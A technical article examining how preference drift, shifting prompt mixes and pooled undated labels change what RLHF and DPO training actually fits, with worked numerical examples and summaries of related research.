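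The shift can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any reward gap. For example, users might grow less satisfied with medical answers and more satisfied with coding answers, by the same amount for every answer to a given prompt. But a shift that depends on the response changes the gaps. Suppose people lose patience with long answers, so that every 100 words now lowers the reward by one unit. Two answers of equal length keep their old gap, while a 600-word answer loses four units relative to a 200-word one.

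A change in the reward gap matters even if the ranking stays the same. If the early labellers' gap fell from +4 to +2, they would still prefer A, but less consistently, and the optimal probability of A would fall from 98.2% to 88.1%. A developer who checks only whether the majority choice has changed would miss this.

### Where each method stores the reward

Two-stage RLHF produces a reward model and a policy, which a developer can store and replace separately. DPO produces only a policy, though Lambert stresses that it is still "learning a reward model at its core". Anyone with both the trained policy and the reference policy can compute β log(π/π_ref) for a response and use it as a score to compare answers to the same prompt.

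The difference matters when new labels arrive, because an RLHF developer can fit a new reward model to them without immediately changing the policy. *DDO-RM* (2026) notes that a reward model's scores are reusable across generated candidates, so the developer can check how the deployed policy's answers score under the new reward. The new model can also change what users see immediately through *best-of-N* sampling, in which the policy generates N answers and the reward model picks one. Rafailov and colleagues found that this worked well as a baseline, with gains levelling off after roughly 64 to 128 samples, but generating that many answers to every query takes too much compute for most uses.

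Changing the policy takes another training run under either method. In RLHF, refitting the reward model leaves a deployed policy unchanged until the developer reruns the reinforcement learning step. DPO has no reward model to replace, so a changed reward means training the policy again on new labels. A DPO run takes comparatively little compute, which makes this less of a handicap.

Repeatedly refitting the reward model also has drawbacks. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it changes the objective during training and creates a feedback loop between the policy and the reward model. The proof for π* assumed a reward that doesn't depend on the policy, so it covers each round of training separately but not the loop as a whole.

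In both methods, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but, as *Controllable AI* (2026) states, "does not repair a stale or exploitable reward". Even at β = 10, the optimum for the early labellers favours A, which most current users like less.

According to Lambert, most DPO training now uses labels from a strong AI model. The reward behind these labels comes from the labelling model and its instructions. As long as the developer keeps both fixed, all the labels can share one reward, as the derivation requires. That reward may differ from the reward of the people who will use the trained model, and it reflects standards the labelling model learned earlier.

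### The derivation for one chosen date

Choosing a date T and using its reward throughout makes the derivation valid again. Son and colleagues write it out this way:

r_T(x,y) = β log( π*_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z_T(x).

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model for labels given at date T cancels Z_T(x) and gives the ordinary DPO loss restricted to those labels. In the example, 26.9% of current labels favour A, so the loss is smallest when the policy gives A 26.9% of the time, which is the current users' optimum.

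This works only if labels for date T exist. In Son and colleagues' setting, the data stops at T−1, so to estimate r_T from the older labels, they have to weight recent ones more heavily and assume a limit on how much preferences can have changed.

Only the judgements need to come from date T, and the responses can be older. If people have compared a pair often enough, the best-fitting log-ratios depend on how often they chose each response, not on who wrote the responses or when. A developer with an old dataset can therefore show the same pairs to new labellers. If the developer reuses the dataset without relabelling it, the new model learns the old reward. Rafailov and colleagues remark that developers would rather reuse public preference datasets than collect new ones, and they did so themselves for summarization and dialogue.

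The reference policy can also carry old preferences. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the DPO derivation also requires the optimal policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. The substitution doesn't need this condition, because equation (6) holds for any reference policy and whatever the sign of the gap. They do show that the optimum can favour the response people like less if the reference policy favours it strongly enough, and they acknowledge that the RLHF optimum has the same property.

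Suppose the developer uses the policy trained on early labels, which gives A 98.2% of the time, as the reference policy for a second DPO run on current labels. The optimal odds of A to B are then e⁴ · e⁻¹ = e³, or about 20 to 1, so even a perfect second run gives A 95.3% of the time. Training on the same current labels with the original uniform reference policy gives A 26.9% of the time.

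## Checking when the prompt distribution matters

The calculations so far have dealt with one prompt at a time, but a training run averages over many. The *prompt distribution*, ρ(x), is the share of the training data that each prompt makes up. The RLHF and DPO results don't need ρ(x) to be fixed in the idealized setting of the derivations. Real training departs from that setting, so the mix of prompts does affect the result.

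### The pointwise argument

With many prompts, the KL-regularized objective is the sum over prompts of ρ(x) · J_x(π), where J_x is the single-prompt objective from the earlier proof. An unrestricted policy can set its response probabilities for one prompt without changing them for any other, so it maximizes the sum by maximizing each J_x separately. Multiplying J_x by a positive weight doesn't change which policy maximizes it. If cooking questions go from 10% of the prompts to 90%, the best policy stays the same for cooking questions and for all other prompts. Shirali and colleagues note in passing that the average over prompts matters in practice but doesn't affect the optimum in theory.

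The same argument works for DPO. Its loss is an average over labels, which we can group by prompt, and the minimum for each group depends only on how often people chose each response. Extra labels for a prompt make the estimate more precise but leave its target where it was. (When the labels mix several rewards, the choice of which *responses* to compare can shift even an unrestricted policy, but that is a separate problem from the choice of prompts.)

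The argument requires a policy that can treat every prompt independently, a β that the developer fixes in advance, and a positive ρ(x) for the prompt in question. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work prompt by prompt. They explicitly assume a policy class expressive enough to reach the optimum on every prompt, and they set aside the problem of estimating preferences on one prompt from labels on similar ones.

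Preference drift changes J_x itself, so it affects even the most flexible policy class, whereas prompt drift changes only the weights and is harmless unless one of the three conditions fails.

### How much the mix of prompts changes

The mix of prompts can change within a few months. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations on its Claude.ai site in November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of the total to 19%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter breaks, and also points to an influx of casual users and to coding work moving from the site to its API. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so the change was mostly in how often each task came up.

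Each of those samples covers a single week, and usage varies from week to week. In the June edition, which uses daily data, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On the day before the US tax deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer who collects prompts over a few days could get an unrepresentative mix even if usage has no long-run trend.

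The mix of prompts also changes over longer periods. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used a language model to classify conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that writing and technical help dominated early non-work conversations with ChatGPT in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and that practical guidance and information seeking grew later.

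It is less clear whether the same people are asking for different things. Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 Copilot users and found that individuals changed very little. The overall trend came from new users who differed from the earlier ones. By contrast, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that its participants started with a narrow set of uses and gradually moved on to sensitive topics such as health. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people have tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up. That count is cumulative and cannot fall, so it is weak evidence that anyone's typical week of prompts has changed.

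If newcomers drive most of the change, prompts and preferences will tend to drift together, because people who ask different questions may also like different answers. A shift in topics is then a reason to check the labels too. Developers can compare the topics in a dated training set with OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026 but leaves out business accounts and the Codex coding tool. Public collections of prompts are riskier to compare against. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat, a public dataset that developers have used for fine-tuning, over-represents expert users and contains many automated requests.

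### Models that share parameters across prompts

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so a training step on one prompt changes its behaviour on others. The condition that fails here is the unrestricted policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does instead. They prove that, with plenty of labels, it finds the policy that minimizes

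Σ n(x,y,y′) · KL( p*(y ≻ y′|x) ‖ p_θ(y ≻ y′|x) ).

Here n(x,y,y′) is the number of times people compared the two responses, p* is the true rate at which they prefer y to y′, and p_θ is the rate that the policy's implicit reward predicts. The result follows because, for each pair, the DPO loss equals this KL divergence plus the entropy of p*, which training can't change.

Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the model can express, picking the nearest one when distances are weighted by the comparison counts. If the model can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter, as in the pointwise argument. Otherwise, the model can't match the true reward everywhere, and the counts determine which comparisons it fits more closely.

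Gopalan and colleagues show how bad this can get with a single prompt and three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is uniform, and the model has one parameter, θ, which gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Both y₁ and y₂ have higher true rewards than y₃, but raising θ makes y₁ more likely and y₂ less likely, so the model can't make both more likely than y₃.

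Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. People prefer y₁ by a gap of 1, and the model's implicit gap for this pair is βθ, so DPO sets θ close to 1/β. But a positive θ also lowers the probability of y₂, the best response. The table shows the results for β = 1, along with those for RLHF with the correct reward on the same one-parameter model and for AuxDPO, the remedy Gopalan and colleagues propose.

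| | y₁ (reward 2) | y₂ (reward 3) | y₃ (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons y₁ against y₃ | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 1.85 |
| RLHF | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 2.42 |
| AuxDPO | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 2.20 |

Here DPO reverses people's preference between y₁ and y₂ and leaves them worse off than with no training, even with unlimited labels from one fixed reward and a perfect optimizer. An uneven split of comparisons among the pairs is enough to cause this, and it needn't be extreme. The reversal begins once comparisons between y₁ and y₃ make up about 65% of the total, if the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. If most comparisons are between y₁ and y₂ instead, θ is negative and the policy improves.

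The example varies the pairs within one prompt, but the sum in the theorem also runs over prompts, so each prompt's share has the same kind of influence. Suppose a model has one parameter, which sets the odds of a long answer against a short one on every prompt. People prefer long answers by a reward gap of 2 on coding prompts and short answers by the same gap on factual questions. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, an unrestricted policy would give long answers 88% of the time for coding and 12% for factual questions, but the one-parameter model has to use the same probability for both. DPO sets that probability at 73% if coding supplies 80% of the labels and at 27% if it supplies 20%. RLHF also depends on the mix, giving 77% and 23%.

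A real model can distinguish a coding request from a factual question and has billions of parameters for treating them differently, so it has to compromise far less than these toy models do. We can't determine how much less from the algebra.

AuxDPO is meant to remove the dependence on the counts. It adds an adjustable number, δ, to the implicit reward of each response in the training data, so that the loss can fit preferences the policy can't express. If the δs were unconstrained, they could fit all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. Gopalan and colleagues therefore multiply each δ by the gradient of the response's log-probability, average the products over prompts and the reference policy's responses, and add a penalty that pushes this average towards zero. When this average is zero, the δs represent a part of the reward that has, to a first approximation, no effect on the RLHF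 optimum. The δs can fit that part, and the policy has to fit the rest.

In the three-response example, the condition forces y₁ and y₂ to have the same δ, so the δs can't account for the gap between them. AuxDPO then sets θ to −0.5/β, however uneven the counts are. This is guaranteed to match RLHF for large β. At β = 10 the two are close (−0.050 for AuxDPO and −0.053 for RLHF), but at β = 1 AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction only half as far as RLHF does. AuxDPO doesn't remove the dependence on the prompt mix, because the RLHF optimum of a restricted model also depends on it, as the long-answer example shows.

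In Gopalan and colleagues' experiments, AuxDPO helped most when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the scores were 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. They also ran twelve comparisons of how well three models ranked good answers above bad ones. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve, while IPO, another variant of DPO, beat AuxDPO in one.

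Training with DPO on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy in five of the ten exam subjects that Gopalan and colleagues list, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. The correct answers to history questions didn't change, so the drop came from a mismatch in prompts, without any preference drift. However, the experiments didn't vary the comparison counts, so they don't establish that AuxDPO does better for the reason the theory gives.

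### A KL budget instead of a fixed penalty

The pointwise argument also assumed a fixed β. Developers who use RLHF often choose how far the policy may move and adjust β to match. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes this as common practice, and Lambert writes of a "KL budget" for training. In *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, a controller raises β when the KL divergence per token is above 0.15 and lowers β when it is below that, keeping β between 0.001 and 100.

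With a budget, the developer maximizes expected reward subject to an average KL divergence of at most ε. The optimum has the same exponential form as before, but β is now whatever value uses up the budget exactly. To find it, start from the divergence of the optimal policy on one prompt, which is E_π*[r]/β − log Z. When β is large, log Z is approximately μ/β + v/(2β²), where μ and v are the mean and variance of the reward over the reference policy's responses, and E_π*[r] is approximately μ + v/β. Subtracting leaves v/(2β²). Averaging over prompts and setting the result equal to ε gives

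β ≈ √( E_x[ Var_ref(r) ] / (2ε) ).

The average over prompts is back, and this time it affects every prompt at once. Take ε = 0.05 and two types of prompt, one with a reward variance of 1 and the other with 0.25. If the first type makes up 20% of the prompts, the average variance is 0.4 and β is 2.0. If it makes up 80%, the average variance is 0.85 and β is about 2.9. (For prompts with two equally likely responses, solving without the approximation gives 1.92 and 2.83.)

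With two responses, those variances correspond to reward gaps of 2 and 1. Changing the mix of prompts lowers the probability of the better response from 73% to 67% on the first type of prompt and from 62% to 59% on the second. This happens even though preferences are unchanged and the policy is unrestricted. High-variance prompts use more of the KL budget, so adding more of them forces the policy closer to the reference on every prompt.

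With a KL budget, a change in preferences on one type of prompt also changes the policy on other types. Suppose the first type makes up 20% of prompts and people's preferences there strengthen, so that the reward gap grows from 2 to 4. Then β rises from 2.0 to about 3, and the probability of the better response on the second type falls from 62% to about 58%, even though preferences on those prompts haven't changed.

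Gölz and colleagues note that for a single prompt, a KL budget and a KL penalty are equivalent, since each budget corresponds to some β. They differ when many prompts share one budget, because the corresponding β then depends on the mix of prompts. Giving every prompt its own budget would remove that dependence. Ordinary DPO avoids it because its loss contains a fixed β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that a single β for all training examples may be suboptimal and adapts it to each one. The pointwise argument still holds as long as each prompt's β depends only on that prompt.

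### Prompts missing from the training data

If ρ(x) = 0, the training objective has no term for prompt x, so its value is the same whatever the policy does on x. Taken literally, this applies to nearly everything users type, because few of their prompts match a training prompt word for word. In practice the model extrapolates from similar prompts, a problem that Gölz and colleagues set aside. It is therefore useful to check whether a dated dataset contains anything close to what people ask now.

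The Claude.ai figures are fairly reassuring because so few of the tasks were new. But a new capability can quickly create a new class of prompts. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), messages about making, analysing or finding media grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT use after the company released a new image model in April 2026. A preference dataset from 2025 would contain few or no judgements of that model's pictures. Preference data can also miss languages. OpenAI reports that more than half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English, so a model trained only on English labels would have to extrapolate the preferences of most users.

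RLHF and DPO respond differently to such a gap. In RLHF, a developer can easily add recent prompts to the policy optimization stage because it needs no labels, but the old reward model still scores the answers. DPO can train only on prompts that have comparisons, so it affects the policy's behaviour on new kinds of prompt only through shared parameters.

### Later turns of a conversation

After the first exchange, the prompt x contains the whole conversation so far, including the model's earlier answers and the user's reactions to them. The policy therefore helps determine its own prompt distribution. Such multi-turn conversations make up a large part of ordinary use. Anthropic reports that the median chat in which Claude produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of user messages per Copilot conversation grew by about half in six months.

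If the reward scores only the next response, the pointwise argument still applies to each conversation history. Changing the policy changes which histories occur, but not the best reply to any of them.

If the reward covers the whole conversation, the best first answer depends on what users do next. Suppose that a short first answer is worth 1 and a long one 0, but some users who get the short answer have to ask a follow-up question, which reduces the reward by 2. Let β = 1 and the reference policy be uniform. If a quarter of users need to ask, the short answer is worth 0.5 on average, and the optimal policy gives it 62% of the time. If three quarters need to ask, the short answer is worth −0.5, and the optimal policy gives it 38% of the time. The optimal policy changes because follow-ups are more frequent, even though users value each answer and dislike each follow-up as much as before.

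This limits what a developer can achieve by relabelling an old dataset. New labellers can update the judgements of the final responses, but the conversations leading up to those responses still contain earlier users' reactions to an earlier model.

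## Working out what training fits when labels come from different dates

Suppose the developer in the running example has pooled labels, half from the early labellers (gap +4) and half from current users (gap −1), and nobody kept the dates. No single reward generated these labels, but training still fits a single gap to them, and with two responses we can calculate it exactly.

### Two responses

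Write w_t for the share of labels from date t, and Δ_t for the reward gap between A and B at that date. The share of pooled labels that favour A is

p̄ = Σ w_t σ(Δ_t).

A reward model has to fit one gap, g, to all of these labels. With plenty of them, its average loss is −p̄ log σ(g) − (1 − p̄) log(1 − σ(g)). The derivative of this with respect to g is σ(g) − p̄, so the loss is smallest when σ(g) = p̄, which means

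g = log( p̄ / (1 − p̄) ).

So training fits the log-odds of the averaged preference probability, not the average reward gap, Σ w_t Δ_t. The same calculation holds for DPO, where g is the gap in implicit reward.

In the example, p̄ = ½ · 0.982 + ½ · 0.269 = 0.625, and g = log(0.625/0.375) = 0.51. The average gap is ½ · 4 − ½ · 1 = 1.5. The table shows the optimal policy for each gap, with a uniform reference policy.

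| Reward | Gap, A minus B | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current users | −1 | 26.9% | 0.005% |
| Fitted to pooled labels | 0.51 | 62.5% | 99.4% |
| Average of the two dates | 1.5 | 81.8% | over 99.99% |
| Early labellers | +4 | 98.2% | over 99.99% |

At β = 0.1 the pooled policy almost always gives A, which most current users like less. Old labels can have this kind of effect even when they are a minority, because the fitted gap turns positive once they make up 32.4% of the total.

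The fitted gap g is a weighted average of the Δ_t, so it always lies between the smallest and largest of them. The weight on each date is proportional to its share of labels, w_t, times the slope of the line joining the points on the logistic curve at Δ_t and g. The curve flattens at both ends, so a strong preference gets a small slope. The slope is 0.102 for the early labellers and 0.236 for the current users. The early labellers therefore supply half the labels but get only 30% of the weight, which gives a fitted gap of 0.30 · 4 − 0.70 · 1 = 0.51, up to rounding.

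Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive a similar weighting for users with different tastes, assuming that the differences between the two responses' features are normally distributed. The standard fit then weights each user by how variable that user's choices are. Users who always give the same answer, perhaps because they care most, get almost no weight.

### A fit with the wrong sign

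The discount on strong preferences can be large enough to reverse the result. Suppose 30% of the labels come from a period when people preferred A by a gap of 6, and 70% from a period when they preferred B by a gap of 1. Then

- average gap: 0.3 · 6 − 0.7 · 1 = +1.1
- share of labels for A: 0.3 · 0.9975 + 0.7 · 0.2689 = 0.4875
- fitted gap: log(0.4875/0.5125) = −0.05

A has the higher average reward, but training slightly favours B. A stronger preference in the first group wouldn't change this. If their gap were 60 instead of 6, the average would be +17.3 and the fitted gap would still be about −0.05, because 30% of the labels can add at most 30 percentage points to A's share. Aouad and colleagues give the reverse example, in which 70% of users mildly favour one response and 30% strongly oppose it, and note that the loss to the population has no upper limit.

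Whether −0.05 is a mistake depends on what the developer wanted. If the 70% are the recent labels, the fit at least has the right sign for current users, while the average has the wrong sign.

Aouad and colleagues show that if preferences are spread symmetrically around their mean, most labels favour the response with the higher average reward, so the sign is always right for the average. Two dates with equal numbers of labels always meet this condition, so the half-and-half dataset could not have produced a reversal. The paper's *sign estimator*, which relies on this symmetry, replaces the logistic loss with one that counts only whether the fitted reward agrees with each label, so the fit follows the majority on each pair. In simulations that used personas modelled on real people and didn't enforce the symmetry, the estimator disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons,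 compared with 12% for the standard fit.

We have no reason to expect dated labels to be symmetric. If early labels make up a quarter of the running example's dataset, the average gap is +0.25 but only 44.7% of labels favour A, so the standard fit and the sign estimator would both pick B.

### Three or more responses

With two responses, a single gap can at least reproduce the pooled share exactly. With three, even that usually fails. Add a medium-length response, C, whose reward lies halfway between those of A and B at both dates. The early labellers prefer A to C by 2 and C to B by 2. For current users both of these gaps are −0.5. Pooling the two groups equally gives:

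| Comparison | Early gap | Current gap | Pooled share for the first response | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +4 | −1 | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| A against C | +2 | −0.5 | 62.9% | 0.53 |
| C against B | +2 | −0.5 | 62.9% | 0.53 |

Under a Bradley-Terry model the gaps have to add up, because r(A) − r(B) equals r(A) − r(C) plus r(C) − r(B). Here 0.53 + 0.53 would have to equal 0.51, so no reward can produce all three gaps, even though each group follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shirali and colleagues prove the general point by multiplying probabilities around a cycle. In a Bradley-Terry model, the product of the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A equals the product of the probabilities that B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. A mixture of two such models usually violates this equality.

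Training can only fit a compromise between the labels. If the labels cover the three pairs equally, the best fit puts A ahead of C by 0.35 and C ahead of B by 0.35, so the fitted gap between A and B is 0.70. That gap was 0.51 before C entered the dataset, even though no one's opinion of A or B has changed. If most comparisons involve C, the fitted gap between A and B approaches 1.06.

### The Borda score

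The order in which the compromise ranks the responses follows a simple rule, although the compromise itself has no simple formula. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. In one of their examples, people's preferences vary with the weekday or the month, and the reward model has no record of when they made each comparison.

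Their theorem is that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to labels with hidden context ranks responses by their *Borda scores*. A response's Borda score is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives it is compared with.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let D be the distribution from which both responses in each comparison are drawn. Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

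Borda(y) = average over z drawn from D of σ( r(y) − r(z) ).

With the fitted rewards r(z) held at their final values, the right-hand side is a strictly increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every response. So a higher Borda score goes with a higher fitted reward, and vice versa. According to Halpern and colleagues, this identity first appeared in work by Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, though all these early versions assumed a single underlying reward.

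Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO, whose implicit reward also orders responses by Borda score. In the RLHF optimum, the ratio π*/π_ref is likewise larger for responses with higher Borda scores.

Apart from that remark about days and months, almost all of this theory, including the results in the rest of this section, is about differences between people. The proofs assume only that some unrecorded variable changes from label to label, so the results also apply when that variable is the date.

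In the example with C, the Borda scores (excluding comparisons of a response with itself) are 62.7% for A, 50% for C and 37.3% for B. Training therefore ranks them A, C, B, the reverse of the current users' order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain why the Borda order can differ from the order of average rewards. In their model, the Borda score averages a response's *percentile* within each hidden context rather than its reward. A response can't rank above the 100th percentile for a date, however much people at that date loved it.

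This tends to favour middling responses. Shirali and colleagues have an example about summaries that works just as well for a taste that swings back and forth. Suppose the labels come equally from three periods:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Period 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Period 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other two lengths, so training ranks them first. The margin is so small that at β = 1 the trained policy would hardly distinguish the three lengths.

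Siththaranjan and colleagues found a larger effect with labels that people gave under two sets of instructions. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. This happened for 52.4% of the prompts after training on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% after training on both. The combined model predicted helpfulness labels correctly 68.2% of the time, not far below the 72.6% for the model trained on helpfulness alone. A developer who changes the labelling instructions halfway through a project and pools the labels could expect a similar result.

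### How the choice of comparisons changes the ranking

The Borda score depends on D, so the ranking can change when the developer samples different responses for comparison. With a single reward this doesn't matter, since a response with a higher reward has a higher Borda score under any D. With mixed rewards it can matter a lot. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, which we can read as two dates with equal numbers of labels:

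| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First date | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second date | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

y₂ ranks first on the averages, and it also beats y₁ in direct comparisons, with 50.2% of the labels. But y₁ does better against y₃, winning 57.5% of the time where y₂ wins 52.0%, so the ranking depends on how often y₃ appears. If y₁ and y₂ have equal sampling shares, raising y₃'s share above 0.037 makes training rank y₁ first instead of y₂. More labels wouldn't prevent this, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

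The fitted gap between y₁ and y₂ is below 0.01 on either side of the switch, so the trained policy barely changes there. If the three responses are equally common, however, the fit puts y₁ ahead by 0.07, while the average reward puts y₂ ahead by 0.5. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy produces y₂ 34% of the time, compared with 51% for the policy that is optimal for the average reward. The example also shows that equal numbers of labels from two dates guarantee that the fitted gap has the same sign as the average reward gap only when there are two responses.

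To measure how common this sensitivity is, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for respondents of different political leanings on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Some change in the sampling distribution would alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions (20%), and the top choice for 136. The sensitivity is probably more common across political leanings in the United States than across a year or two of drift in what people want from a chatbot, but nobody has run the same calculation on dated labels.

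### Why anonymous labels can't reveal the average

No algorithm can recover the average reward from pooled, undated labels, even with only two responses. In the half-and-half dataset, 62.5% of the labels favour A. The same share favours A in a dataset with 85% of its labels from a period when the gap was about +1.02 and 15% from a period when it was −10. The average gap is +1.5 in the first dataset and −0.6 in the second. Without dates, the labels show only what share favours each response, and that share is the same in both datasets.

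Shirali and colleagues prove a general version for two or more responses. One of their arguments starts with any group of people, multiplies all their rewards by 100, and has them supply only 1% of the labels. The other 99% come from people who are indifferent between all the responses. The average rewards stay the same, but the labels are now almost pure coin flips. An algorithm that could rank responses by average reward from a bounded number of labels would also have to do so from coin flips, which is impossible. No such algorithm can find the optimal policy for the average reward either, because that policy's implicit reward would reveal the average.

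Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, show that a mixture of exactly two Bradley-Terry models over at least five responses is *generically identifiable*. This means that if we knew the exact pooled probability for every pair, we could work out both sets of rewards and the share of each, except in a negligible fraction of cases. This is compatible with the dilution argument because exact probabilities require unlimited labels, and the dilution argument shows that no fixed number of labels is enough for every mixture.

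For dated preferences, the positive result has limited use. It needs comparisons of every pair among five responses to the same prompt, while a typical preference dataset has one or a few pairs per prompt. It also recovers the two rewards only up to their order, so the developer would not learn which one is current. Gradual drift also involves more than two dates. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that, for a related model of full rankings, mixtures of (n+1)/2 or more components over n responses are not identifiable. Pairwise labels contain less information than full rankings, so with five responses, the rewards can be unidentifiable with as few as three dates.

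Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose getting around the impossibility by recording how long people take to choose. They use a standard psychological model in which evidence for one option builds up as a random walk until it reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the walk drift faster, so the person answers sooner. If everyone has the same threshold, a suitably weighted average of choices and response times converges on the average reward gap, even when each anonymous person gives only one label. In tests on synthetic data and on choices between sooner and later payments, the method kept improving with more data, whereas a fit to choices alone levelled off at a biased answer. Preference datasets for language models don't normally include response times, and the assumption of a shared threshold may fail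 if labellers get quicker with practice.

Another remedy is to have every type of user label the same pair. Shirali and colleagues show that if training keeps only the pairs on which all types agree, the odds depend on the sum of the reward gaps. In the running example, both groups choose A with probability 0.982 · 0.269 = 0.264, and both choose B with probability 0.018 · 0.731 = 0.013. The ratio is 20.1, or e³, so the gaps sum to 3 and average 1.5. However, training discards all the disagreements, which are 72% of the pairs here. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types, every direct loss of this kind that finds the right policy has to discard the disagreements.

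In an experiment with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text, ordinary DPO agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs when trained on anonymous labels and 71.7% when trained on unanimous labels. Reward models agreed on 89.6% and 93.9%, respectively. Pooling the users' labels therefore lowered agreement by 4.3 percentage points for both methods.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

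The examples so far don't show how bad the worst case is. Gölz and colleagues measure it by *distortion*, the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people get, on average, half the utility they could have had. They take the worst case over all populations, assuming unlimited labels.

Their bounds depend on a number k, which they call β but which is unrelated to the KL penalty. They scale each person's utilities, u, to lie between 0 and 1 and set the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ to σ( k · (u(y₁) − u(y₂)) ). So k is the largest reward gap anyone can have, in the units of the running example. If people would choose the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons, k is log 99, or about 4.6.

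| Method | Distortion | At k = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one label per person | at least (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)) | at least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | equal to that lower bound | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO, no limit on KL divergence | above the lower bound, at most its square | above 2.34, at most 5.50 |
| RLHF and DPO, limited KL divergence | can grow exponentially with k | no upper bound established |
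| RLHF and DPO, limited KL divergence, correlated pairs | unbounded | unbounded |

The lower bound comes from a population that we can again read as a history. For a short time, which produced a share p of the labels, people had utility 1 for one response, a, and 0 for every other response. For the rest of the time, they had a tiny utility ε for every response except a. We can choose ε so that the two periods cancel and every pair splits 50–50, which leaves no clue in the labels about which response is a. But the average utility of a is higher than that of the others by the factor in the first row, because the logistic curve shrinks the effect of the one strong preference but not of the many weak ones. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) explains that the factor grows with k because, when people choose very consistently, a label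 shows which response they prefer but not how strongly.

*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the lower bound by not using a reward. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons. Such a policy is an equilibrium of a game between two policies, so even the allowed policy with the highest average utility does not beat it on average.

RLHF does worse because its reward fits some pairs of responses at the expense of others. The exponential case uses three responses, a, b and c. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, which people mostly prefer, so the reward fits those comparisons well but fits a against b poorly. The reference policy almost never produces c, and the KL limit keeps c rare in the trained policy too, so the trained policy has to choose between a and b, where the reward fits worst. An old dataset could resemble this case if its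 comparisons feature responses from earlier models that the current reference policy would rarely write. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does better when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself.

These are worst cases based on artificial populations. The bounds also don't apply to the current users specifically. With the half-and-half labels and no KL limit, Nash learning would always give A, because 62.5% of the labels favour it.

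### Recorded dates and a current target

One difference between drift and disagreement between users is that the hidden variable in drift is the date of each label, which labelling platforms usually store even if the published triples omit it. A developer who has the dates can fit each period separately, which gives +4 and −1 in the running example without having to separate a mixture, or can give recent labels more weight.

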